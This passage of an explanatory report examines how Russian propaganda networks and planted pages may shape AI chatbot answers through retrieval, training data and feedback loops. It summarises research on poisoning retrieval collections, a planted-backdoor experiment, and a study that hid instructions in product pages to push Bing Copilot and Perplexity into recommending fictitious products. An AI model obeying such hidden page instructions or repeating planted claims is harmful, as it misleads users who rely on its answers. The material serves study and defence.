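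One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Only Russian state-aligned sites had reported this, and GDI says it had not happened. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

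These results are compatible with AI systems rarely repeating false claims in ordinary use. If one question in a hundred fell into such a void and an AI system repeated the false claim in 70% of those cases, an audit of ordinary questions would find the problem in fewer than 1% of answers. Anyone who asked about Volnoye would still be quite likely to encounter it. How often people ask such questions is unknown, because AI companies don't publish enough data about what their users ask.

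Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would link to the Pravda network on all kinds of topics. This is a reasonable test of whether Pravda has broadly changed how AI systems describe the war, and the study found that it had not. But it is a poor test of whether the network influences answers at all, because mass publication should work best in data voids. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, similarly argues that the study doesn't contradict the broader trend NewsGuard identified.

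"LLMs grooming or data voids?" considers it unlikely that Pravda targets data voids, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that copies indiscriminately can fill gaps without knowing where they are. Copilot cited its pages on Armenian laboratories, though its owners may have had no plan to target that subject.

flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critique of the Demos report, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but objects that this doesn't show that Russia designed the websites to manipulate AI. The objection is fair, because audits of answers can't establish why someone published a page.

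### Retrieval at answer time

The network's claims could get into an answer in three ways. An AI system may find the network's pages when it searches, its model may have learned the claims in training, or the system may read a more reputable page that took its information from the network.

If retrieval is responsible for the network's claims appearing in AI answers, the answers should link to its pages, and the claims should disappear when researchers block those pages or turn off search. Such links appeared in 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers and in answers to two of 30 queries in the NDR investigation. People outside these tests also follow the links. In the last quarter of 2025, Claude supplied nearly 10% of referrals to the site News Pravda, according to web traffic data in Channel 24's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, though this could still be a small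 number of visits because the site has so few readers.

However, many false answers did not link to the network. NewsGuard found 151 answers that repeated a false claim but only 56 that linked to Pravda, so at least 95 repeated one without linking to it. Two of the ten chatbots it tested never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini never linked to Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made up an answer. Both audits let the chatbots choose whether to search, and neither repeated the questions with search turned off, which would have narrowed down the possibilities.

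### Absorption in training

To prove that Pravda has influenced a model's training, researchers would need to show the model repeating, without searching, a claim it could only have learned from Pravda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to this. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that makes it easy for crawlers to copy the whole site.

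The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them. It completed a 2023 article from the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site. Being in Common Crawl is evidently not enough for the model to reproduce a text, perhaps because Meta's filters removed those pages or because few other sites had copied them.

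None of this tests Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab says the archived articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", which goes well beyond its evidence. The 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds around two billion pages a month, and they would still have to pass developers' filters. DFRLab also cites the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, but that experiment planted a backdoor rather than changing a model's answers about a topic like Ukraine. The concern is more plausible for subjects and languages with little other text, where a few thousand articles could be a large share of a model's training data.

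Even if a model can complete an article word for word, that doesn't prove its answers would present the article's claims as true. A model can memorise a text about biolabs and still answer that the story is false when someone asks about it.

A better test is now possible with models trained on pages from 2025. Alyukov and colleagues wrote five questions about claims that they had found only in Pravda-linked sources, including one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. Researchers could put these questions to a newer model with search turned off. They would have to consider that the questions have since appeared in a published paper. The network also copies its stories from elsewhere, so a model that repeats a claim might have learned it from the original Telegram post. Repeated errors from the network's machine translation would be better evidence that a model learned from the network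 than the claims themselves.

### Laundering through other sites

Other websites often cite the Pravda network, so its claims could reach AI systems that never retrieve a Pravda page. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. AI systems both train on Wikipedia and cite it heavily.

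A link to the network doesn't mean the Wikipedia article contains propaganda, though. Many of the Russian pages were biographies or covered regional politics, and many of the Ukrainian ones documented Russian military losses. On X, users who wrote Community Notes (short corrections attached to posts) mostly linked to the network to debunk it.

ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81% treated the network as a credible source, while 3% explained that it was part of a Russia-aligned operation. More than three-quarters were commentary sites, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also cited it as credible. ISD warns that search engines can count even a critical link as a sign of trust and rank the network's pages higher as a result, but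 it did not measure whether this happened.

The clearest example of laundered propaganda in an AI answer involves RT rather than Pravda. In ISD's earlier audit, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes. It cited the English-language article in German, Italian and Spanish answers, listing it alongside verified sources. A filter that blocked only RT's domain would have missed the repost.

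To show the same for Pravda, researchers would need to find an AI answer that takes a false claim from a Wikipedia article or news page, then show that the page got the claim from the network. DFRLab and ISD documented the links between websites but did not trace them to AI answers.

A GDI experiment gives some indication of how much other pages contribute. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search and compared 34 pairs of answers. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13. If Claude had depended on the blocked sites, agreement should have fallen sharply. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and GDI's list covered Russian state-aligned sites in general. But the result suggests that the claims were also available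 from sites not on the list, or that Claude would agree with the claims without such sources.

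## What happens when AI answers are published and retrieved again?

In simulations, AI answers that are added to the pool of searchable pages push the original pages out of the results and become more and more alike. On average, they don't become noticeably less accurate. False answers that one team planted at the start still affected the output ten rounds later, though they became slightly less common. All of these simulations used closed sets of documents, so they don't show how often this happens on the web.

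### Ten rounds on a closed set of documents

The best-known early simulation comes from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took 200 questions from each of four standard question-answering datasets and a collection of documents written by people. They then ran the following process:

1. Five language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, each wrote a short document answering each question from memory, and the researchers added these documents to the collection.
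2. A search method retrieved five documents for each question.
3. Each model wrote a new 100-word document based on those five and its own knowledge.
4. The software deleted telltale phrases such as "As an AI language model" and added the new documents to the collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeated until the tenth round.

The machine-written documents improved search results at first. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, BM25 found a correct answer in its top five results for 62.5% of questions before the researchers added the documents and 82% afterwards. But between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five fell by an average of 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another. The models' own answers stayed about as accurate as before.

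Search can get worse without affecting the answers. Suppose a model gets a question wrong. Its wrong document joins the collection, and similar ones are added in later rounds until they outrank the human-written page with the right answer. The search score drops, but the model's answer was already wrong. When a model gets a question right, extra correct documents don't raise the search score, because it only requires one correct document in the top five.

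By the tenth round, the top results almost always included the correct answer if the model got the question right, and almost never did if it got the question wrong. Fewer than 1% of answers changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. The search had mostly stopped returning pages that could have corrected a mistake, even though average accuracy looked good.

Human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results by the end, partly because of the study's design. By then the collection held about 50 machine-written documents for each question, all written to answer that exact question, and nobody had added new human ones. The first round, with only five machine-written documents per question, is better evidence that search methods rank such text highly. One embedding-based method gave these documents 81% to 86% of the top five places, depending on the dataset, while BM25 gave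 them 20% to 58%. Source bias may have contributed, but a short document that directly answers the question may also deserve a high rank.

When Chen and colleagues switched to more capable models as the rounds went on, the answers improved, but the human-written share of BM25's top five results still fell from 78% to 6% on one dataset and from 87% to 19% on another. They also tried using a detector to remove machine-written documents. This kept the human share above 30% on the dataset they examined most closely, but answers became less accurate on all four datasets, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human pages.

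### False answers planted at the start

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when someone starts the process with false information. For each question, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated several plausible wrong answers. The researchers picked one at random and had each of the five models write a document supporting it. These documents replaced those from the first step, and the rounds continued as before.

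Depending on the dataset, only 48% to 64% of the documents the models wrote supported the planted answer, and 6% to 16% supported the correct one instead. That was still enough for the system to give the planted answer more often than the correct one on two of the four datasets. BM25 was the most resistant of the four search methods in this test, and answers that relied on it contained fewer of the planted claims.

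The planted false answers persisted through the rounds but became slightly less common, while correct answers became slightly more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' own knowledge, or human documents retrieved in the early rounds, may have corrected some of the errors.

This experiment comes close to a complete loop, but the original false documents stayed in the collection throughout, so a wrong answer in round ten could have come directly from them. Deleting the planted documents after the first round would have shown whether the false answers survived without them.

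The questions also made errors easier to correct. They came from public datasets with known answers, so the models had often learned the right answer in training, and human-written documents could confirm it. But a model will not have learned how quiet the Halden 3 is.

### Accurate pages that crowd out the originals

Even an accurate page can displace its sources. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested both accurate and misleading machine-written pages. The researchers work for NAVER, which runs a large South Korean search engine. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public search dataset, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. In each of 20 rounds, they added one machine-written page per question, until such pages made up two-thirds of the pool.

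In the first scenario, GPT-5-nano acted as an SEO specialist, combining several of the original pages into a new article with keywords likely to help the article rank. In the second, the model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones.

The table gives the results after ten rounds, when half of the pool was machine-written. Exposure is the share of machine-written pages among the ten that the ranker passed to the answering model.

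| Added pages | Ranker | Exposure | Share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| Search-optimised | Language model | 76% | 79% | 71% |
| Deliberately false | BM25 | 24% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Deliberately false | Language model | 0.01% | 0% | 69% |

Before the researchers added any pages, about 68% of answers were correct with either ranker. With 1,000 questions, the small changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

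Choosing pages at random would have given an exposure of 50% at this point, so both rankers favoured the optimised pages. By the last round, exposure to those pages was about 80% with either ranker, compared with 67% for random choice.

A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked every page against the reference answers and judged 66.8% of the optimised pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so these results shouldn't be read as evidence of deception. For a user who only wants the right answer, the new pages were often an improvement. But the original publishers lost their place in the results, and the answers came to rely on sources that looked separate but were copied from the same ten pages. If the Halden review were one of those ten, a model that combined them could spread its laboratory claim across several articles. Yu and colleagues did not track individual claims, so it's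 unclear how often this would happen.

The false pages did much worse. BM25 ranked them well below where a random choice would have put them, although Yu and colleagues call it critically vulnerable to them. Its exposure to them fell to 19% in the last round, even though there were more of them by then. The answering model almost never cited the false pages that were retrieved.

This resistance may not extend to false claims about obscure subjects. The language-model ranker could have rejected the false pages because it detected their errors, because the pages were clickbait, or because they addressed the question less directly than the originals. Only the first reason involves checking facts, and that works only if the model has already learned them. Also, 38.4% of the false pages still answered the question correctly.

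The researchers prepared all the pages in advance and added them to the pool on a fixed schedule, so no answer influenced the pages in later rounds. The results show what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. Testing what happens when a model reads its own answers would require a different design.

### A model that reads its own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions in January 2026. They had a model answer each question ten times from those pages. They then removed the citations from one or more of the answers and had the model expand each of these into an online article without changing its meaning. The articles became sources for the next round.

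Most of the questions involved comparing named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest were open-ended, such as how to improve your personal branding. The researchers left out factual questions because their answers should all be the same.

The simulation had three versions, which differed in how the new articles reached the model. The table shows how many questions ended in "collapse" with GPT-5.2 Chat.

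| Version | What happens after each round | Rounds | Comparison questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Ten new articles replace every source | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One new article joins the pool, and a search picks the ten most relevant passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

For comparison questions, collapse means that all ten answers in a round name exactly the same things. For open-ended questions, it means that GPT-5.2 classified every pair of answers it checked as paraphrases. Neither definition depends on whether the answers are any good.

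Across all models and versions, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. By the rates that Druck and Smith report, about 126 of these already met the definition of collapse before any self-written article was involved, which leaves more than a thousand runs in which the variety disappeared later. As a control, they also ran the process without adding self-written articles, and no collapse occurred.

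The effect also appeared outside OpenAI's models. In Replace One, 92% of comparison questions collapsed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% with Gemini 3 Pro. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things were less likely to collapse, but the correlations were modest.

The speed of the collapse is more surprising than the final rates. In Replace One, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, up from 3% at the start, though the model had read just one self-written article alongside at least four original pages. When self-written articles replaced every source, the figure for the same round was not much higher, at 28.7%.

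### One question, round by round

"Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" shows how this works. The researchers ran this question through Replace One with GPT-5.2.

In round 1, the model gave ten answers based on six web pages, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie.

In round 2, an article based on one of the ten answers replaced one of the six pages. The whole article favoured whoever that answer happened to name, leaving everyone else with one source fewer.

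**Rounds 3 and 4.** The same thing happened again, but the new articles came from answers that earlier articles had already influenced.

In round 5, all ten answers named the same streamers. They included xQc, who had been in half of the first answers, but not Ninja, who had also appeared often at first.

The list then stayed the same until the end of the run.

When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time. Chance determines which answers become articles, and later rounds preserve the result. *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own version of the study, compares this to rolling a die ten times without getting a 2 and then reweighting the die to match those rolls, so that a 2 can never come up again.

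An item that appears in every first-round answer can still disappear later. In a Replace All run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* was in all ten first-round answers but had disappeared by round ten. Across the study, though, items that appeared in every first-round answer dropped out only about 7% to 10% of the time, while those that appeared in only a few dropped out very often. If shopping questions followed the same pattern, a planted product that appeared in one out of ten first-round answers would probably disappear, and one that appeared in nearly all of them would probably stay.

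### Does a model favour its own answers?

The self-written articles had a large influence partly because the model cited them so often. Their citation rate in the second round of Replace One was 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for original pages that a detector classed as human-written and 9.4% for those it classed as machine-written. So text that reads like AI writing got little or no advantage by itself.

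The self-written articles may simply have been better sources. They answered the exact question, whereas an ordinary web page might only touch on it. Druck and Smith tested this by having GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and whether it answered the question directly. The self-written articles scored higher than the other sources on most qualities, with the largest gap on directness, but the two groups tied on accuracy.

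The researchers then looked only at sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, which left 75 self-written articles and 118 original pages. The self-written articles still had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the original pages. In a regression that accounted for all eight scores, being self-written added about 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate, while being machine-written by some other means added nothing.

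A model therefore seems to favour its own articles for reasons that these quality scores don't capture. At least two explanations are possible. Its own style may be easier for the model to use, or it may cite the article because the article gives the answer the model would have given anyway. Druck and Smith say their data can't separate these explanations. They suggest adding an article that gives a different answer, or testing whether one model favours another's articles.

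If the effect depends on agreement with what the model would already say, it doesn't help the Halden review as long as the model would otherwise recommend another purifier. But once the review has changed an answer, an article based on that answer could be cited more often than the review was. If the effect depends on style, the article's content hardly matters, but the advantage may disappear when a person rewrites the text or another company's model reads it.

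One reason for caution about the study as a whole is that Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) also noted in June, when it reported the first results, that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. However, Graphite has published the raw data, and several of its choices made collapse less likely. Early tests with shorter answers, or with unedited answers as sources, had collapsed faster.

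The larger problem is that no new human pages enter the simulation. In the Search version, which is the most realistic, the pool gains only one self-written article between rounds, so a run that lasts all 30 rounds ends with 29 of them on a single question. Druck and Smith acknowledge that people would keep publishing other content, but say that simulating this would require too many extra assumptions. In research on training, a supply of real data strongly affects whether model collapse occurs. Nobody has run the equivalent test here, so the 79.6% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for the web.

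In another respect, the simulation may understate the problem. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a list of films and then writes an article about them puts the model's answer into human-written text. An AI detector wouldn't flag the article, but the article could narrow later answers in much the same way as AI-written text. The three writers of shopping guides in the Halden example may well have worked this way.

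### Three models that share one database

Real AI systems also read pages that other companies' models wrote. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with the small models Llama 3.1 8B (United States), DeepSeek 7B (China) and Mistral 7B (France). The models shared a database that started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split about evenly among positive, neutral and negative.

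At each step, every model read a random half of the database and wrote a one-sentence answer about the future of Bitcoin. It did this 40 times so that the researchers could measure its typical answer, and one of the 40 was added to the database. The database started with 20 sentences, none of them machine-written, and gained three machine-written ones at each step. These were in the majority by step 7 and made up 90% of the database after step 60.

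The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists for each model, and combined the distances between the three averages into one figure. This figure fell from just over 20 to about 5 in 60 steps.

At step 1, Llama predicted that the price would stay around $30,000, DeepSeek mentioned PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla, and Mistral mentioned digital currencies issued by central banks. By step 60, these details had disappeared, and all three models predicted growing mainstream adoption despite volatility and security concerns, in nearly the same words. A planted detail such as the Halden's laboratory test might disappear in the same way, although these models had to fit half a database into one sentence, which left little room for details.

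Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They describe each model as a mixture of fixed opinions, for example 70% optimistic and 30% pessimistic. At every step, each model reads *k* items from the shared database and adjusts its weights towards what it has read. Since all the models move towards the same average, the expected difference between any two of them is multiplied at each step by about

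(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*

For large *k*, this is close to 1/*e*, or 0.37, so the expected difference shrinks by almost two-thirds at every step.

The proof has a gap, however. An expected difference of zero doesn't mean that the models agree, because the difference would also average zero if half the time one model were far more optimistic than the other, and half the time far more pessimistic. The models did converge in five simulated runs of the simplified system, so the conclusion may well be right, but the published sketch doesn't prove it.

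The experiment with real models was also very small, with one question and one run. The models read random sentences, so there was no ranker for a manipulator to influence. The researchers don't consider the convergence good or bad in itself, which is reasonable, because three models can agree on something true as easily as on something false.

### A planted claim and a live index

None of these experiments followed a planted falsehood through several rounds on a live search index. The appendix to *Spiral of Silence* comes closest, but every new document there entered the collection automatically and was ranked mainly by how well its text matched the question. On the web, an article based on an AI answer may never rank. Search engines also consider links and the site's reputation, and other people keep publishing pages on the same subject. These factors could stop a loop early, or sustain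 it if, for instance, a well-known site repeats the claim.

Liu and colleagues planted invented details about the Cactus Gravity Protocol and then deleted their posts, but they never turned the AI answers into new articles. A live test could use the same details and add that step. Researchers would publish articles based on the AI answers, delete the original posts, wait for the stored copies to expire and then ask the AI systems again.

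Such a test would put false information into real search results, and the researchers might not be able to remove it if other sites copied it. Using a harmless claim about an invented subject would reduce the risk, but few pages would compete with it, so the researchers would learn little about subjects that many people write about.

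## When does manipulation grow from round to round, and when does it fade?

A planted claim keeps growing only if each page that carries it leads, on average, to more than one new page that repeats it. Otherwise it levels off while manipulators keep publishing and fades after they stop. At the exposure levels researchers have measured in simulations, a claim would keep growing only if AI answers were the source for about two-thirds of all new pages on its subject. That seems unlikely for the web as a whole, but it could happen on a narrow subject.

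### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study. Imagine all the web pages about quiet nursery purifiers, and suppose that in each round a new set of pages replaces the old one. Three numbers determine what happens:

- *s* is the share of new pages that manipulators publish.
- *q* is the share of new pages whose writers copy their claims from AI answers.
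- *k* is exposure divided by the manipulated share of the pool. If 10% of the pages are manipulated but they make up 15% of the results the AI system reads, *k* is 1.5.

If manipulated pages make up a share *x* of the pool, they make up *kx* of what the AI system reads. Suppose its answers repeat their claims in the same proportion. The manipulated share of the next set of pages is then *s* + *qkx*, and it stops changing when

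*x* = *s* / (1 − *qk*)

This formula works while *qk* is below 1 and exposure is below 100%. The product *qk* is the average number of new manipulated pages that each existing one produces, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

The table assumes that manipulators publish 5% of new pages. The values of *k* other than 1 come from the simulation by Yu and colleagues, at the point where half the pool was machine-written.

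| Pages and ranker | *k* | *q* | *qk* | Long-run manipulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pages, neutral ranker | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 8% |
| False pages, BM25 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Search-optimised pages, BM25 | 1.36 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 11% |
| Search-optimised pages, language-model ranker | 1.52 | 0.7 | 1.06 | Grows until it saturates |

The share of manipulated content rises from 5% to 8% even with a neutral ranker, because some writers copy manipulated claims. With optimised pages and BM25, it rises from 5% in the first round to 7.7%, 9.2% and 10% in the next three, and levels off at 11%. If the manipulators then stop, it falls by almost half each round and is below 1% after four rounds.

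In the last row, the share reaches about 67% after ten rounds. By then the AI system reads only manipulated pages, and the share settles at 75% because only the 25% of writers who work independently publish anything else. The claim would persist even if the manipulators stopped, because existing copies would lead to enough new ones.

### How far to trust these numbers

*k* changes with the share of machine-written pages in the pool. For optimised pages in the simulation, it was 1.29 under BM25 when machine-written pages made up a third of the pool, 1.36 at half and 1.21 at two-thirds. With the language-model ranker, it was 1.35, 1.52 and 1.20 at the same shares. *k* has to fall towards 1 as such pages fill the pool, because exposure can't exceed 100%. If the last row of the table used these changing values, the share would settle near 60% instead of 75%.

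A bigger problem is that Yu and colleagues reported no figures for pools between 0% and 33%, although most of the table's results are between 6% and 11%. Rapid growth might never start if *k* is lower when manipulated pages are rare. With *q* at 0.7 and *k* at 1.2, for example, the share would stop at 31%.

All these figures come from one set of 1,000 questions. The optimised pages were also more accurate than the originals, so applying their *k* to a false claim assumes the manipulator can hide the claim in an equally useful page. The Halden review might be such a page, since most of its claims about the purifier could be true.

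The model also assumes that an AI system repeats what it reads, but in the simulation the answering model almost never cited the false pages it received. If *k* were based on citations instead of exposure, the long-run share of false pages would be barely above 5%, so the loop would add almost nothing. For optimised pages under BM25, basing *k* on citations would raise the long-run share from 11% to 13%.

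The values of *q* are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how many new web pages take their claims from AI answers. The share of articles that AI writes is a poor substitute, because a model can write an article without searching, and a person can copy claims from an AI answer.

Finally, old pages usually stay online, which makes the process much slower but doesn't change where the share levels off. With optimised pages and BM25, the pool would have to become 4.6 times as large for the share to get halfway from its current value to 11%. The runaway case, which took ten rounds when new pages replaced old ones, would require a pool about 14,000 times its original size. However, an AI system that favours recent pages leaves out much of the old material, so the process runs closer to the speed it would have if new pages replaced old ones.

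### Do search systems favour machine-written text?

Source bias could raise *k*, because language models write many of the planted and copied pages. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and searched the combined collections. To check that the rewrites hadn't become more relevant, the researchers and their colleagues compared 100 pairs without knowing which version was which, and judged the two versions equally relevant in all but one pair.

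All four neural (embedding-based) retrievers favoured the rewrites. On the scientific abstracts, ANCE, one of the four, put the human version of a correct document first for 15.3% of queries and Llama 2's version first for 24.7%. BM25 put the human version first more often than Llama 2's (26.7% against 21.0%), but favoured neither version when ChatGPT did the rewriting. The bias was strongest in monoT5, a re-ranker, which is a model that reorders the results of a first search. It put the human version first for 19.7% of queries and Llama 2's first for 39.7%.

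Because half of each collection was machine-written, these results give a rough estimate of *k*. When monoT5 put a correct document first, it was the machine-written version 67% of the time, which gives a *k* of 1.34. For the four retrievers, *k* ranges from 1.04 to 1.26, and for BM25 it is about 0.9. Source bias therefore can't explain why BM25 favoured the optimised pages in the NAVER simulation, and the pages' keywords are a more likely explanation.

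### The dispute over the cause

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers match machine-written text more easily because it is more focused and has lower perplexity, which means its wording is easier for a language model to predict. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation by having a model rewrite documents with varying degrees of randomness and comparing each version's perplexity with its relevance score.

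Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original bias but questioned whether it is built into neural retrievers. They noted that every retriever in the first study had been trained on human relevance labels from the MS MARCO search dataset. One of them, Contriever, favoured human-written text on both collections before this training and machine-written text afterwards.

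The training text also affected the rankings. After training on human-written Wikipedia passages, Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine-written version first for 14.6%. After training on machine-written versions of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. This suggests a second, slower loop, in which rankers trained on AI text from the web come to prefer AI text. But one of the four models still favoured human Wikipedia passages after training on the machine-written ones.

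To test the perplexity explanation, Xion and Nejdl checked how often a retriever gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable to it. This happened about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on the scientific abstracts.

They write in their abstract that training on MS MARCO "consistently shifts the rankings toward LLM-generated text", but their tables are less clear. The top result shifted toward LLM-generated text in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, the retriever strongly favoured LLM-generated text before training and did so less or not at all afterwards. Some of the retrievers they trained themselves also became much worse at search. One put a correct document first for 46% of the scientific queries before training and for less than 10% afterwards, so its preferences may not be a good guide to those of working search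 systems.

A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the main conclusion. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences. When the researchers trained three of these on MS MARCO, preferences moved towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 cases. In the other eight cases, training weakened an existing preference for machine-written text. Both studies suggest that this training pulls retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine-written text, whatever their initial preference.

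Huang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences think the labelled passages are the cause. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable and contain slightly rarer words than the rest, and machine-written text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can learn to treat these features as signs of relevance even when they have nothing to do with the query.

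This explanation is plausible, but perplexity is only weakly related to a retriever's scores. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl similarly found that perplexity is nearly useless for predicting which of two passages a retriever will prefer. Other features of the writing probably matter more.

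Whether manipulation grows depends more on the size of the bias than on its cause. Averaged over the five retrievers and 14 datasets, Huang and colleagues' results correspond to a *k* of about 1.1, ranging from 1.01 to 1.34. In the model with *q* at 0.4, a *k* of 1.1 raises the long-run share from 8.3% to 8.9%. Source bias on its own is therefore unlikely to turn a fading claim into a growing one. But most of these retrievers are older research models, and commercial search companies don't publish enough about their rankers for outsiders to repeat the test.

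Source bias also helps honest publishers who use AI, so the Halden review would gain nothing from it if nearly every page about purifiers were machine-written.

### Which retrieved pages does the model believe?

A page's influence also depends on how the answering model uses it. Druck and Smith's simulation, for example, suggested that a model favours its own articles. *Perplexity Trap* cites separate studies that found a related bias in language models used to grade text. These models overrated machine-written text, which the studies attribute to a preference for the models' own output, for likely wording or for familiar text.

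Models also often prefer sources whose wording or meaning closely overlaps with the user's request, according to a 2024 study by Wan, Wallace and Klein. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) cite that study in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* and saw the same effect in their own tests. When a planted sentence echoed the wording of a request for a camera, the planted camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wording.

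A page copied from an AI answer has an advantage because the answer was written for a question that other users may ask in similar words. A laboratory report on purifier noise might be far more credible than a shopping guide but never use the phrase "quietest nursery purifier". If the model relies on the guide because it contains that phrase, the guide's claim will spread more than the exposure figures suggest.

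### Publishers copy what works

So far, *s* and *k* have stayed fixed, but publishers react to what they see. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) notes that publishers can observe search rankings, citations, traffic from AI systems and changes in their answers. If the Halden review starts to appear in AI answers, other purifier makers can commission reviews in the same style.

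Imitation raises *s*, and the long-run manipulated share rises proportionally as long as exposure stays below 100%. But manipulators don't all benefit equally, because an AI system reads a limited number of pages and a tenth fake review competes with the first nine. The answers as a whole can therefore become less reliable even as each manipulator gets less for its money.

Nestaas and colleagues tested this kind of competition on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They created pages for fictitious products on their own website, hid instructions to the AI system in some of them, and asked the systems for recommendations. In one test against real cameras, the hidden text raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate in Bing from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for real cameras stayed at 57.9%.

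The researchers then had four fictitious products compete and increased the number of pages with hidden instructions from none to all four. They report that a seller always had an incentive to add hidden instructions, however many rivals had already done so. But as more sellers added them, the AI systems recommended all the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained such instructions.

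This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whether or not the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. The attackers' competition also limits the manipulation, because when a model recommends nothing, other writers have no recommendation to copy.

The experiment probably overstates how well such attacks would work today. The researchers told the AI systems to look at their website, so the pages didn't have to rank on their own. They also reported the problem to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections. False reviews without hidden instructions are harder to recognise as attacks, so models might still answer when they encounter several of them.

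### A payoff table for two purifier makers

Hu modeled the attackers' dilemma with two companies that compete in every period. This example uses his formulas with invented numbers. Two purifier makers share a market worth $100,000 a month in profit. An attack on the AI system's ranking costs $5,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. If only one company's attack succeeds, it gets the whole market. If both succeed, the AI system's recommendations become so poor that the market shrinks to $40,000, which the companies split. If neither succeeds, they split the $100,000.

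| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | You $50,000, rival $50,000 | You $20,000, rival $75,000 |
| **You attack** | You $75,000, rival $20,000 | You $34,200, rival $34,200 |

Attacking earns a company $75,000 instead of $50,000 if its rival refrains, and $34,200 instead of $20,000 if its rival attacks. So in a single month both companies attack, and each earns $15,800 less than if both had refrained.

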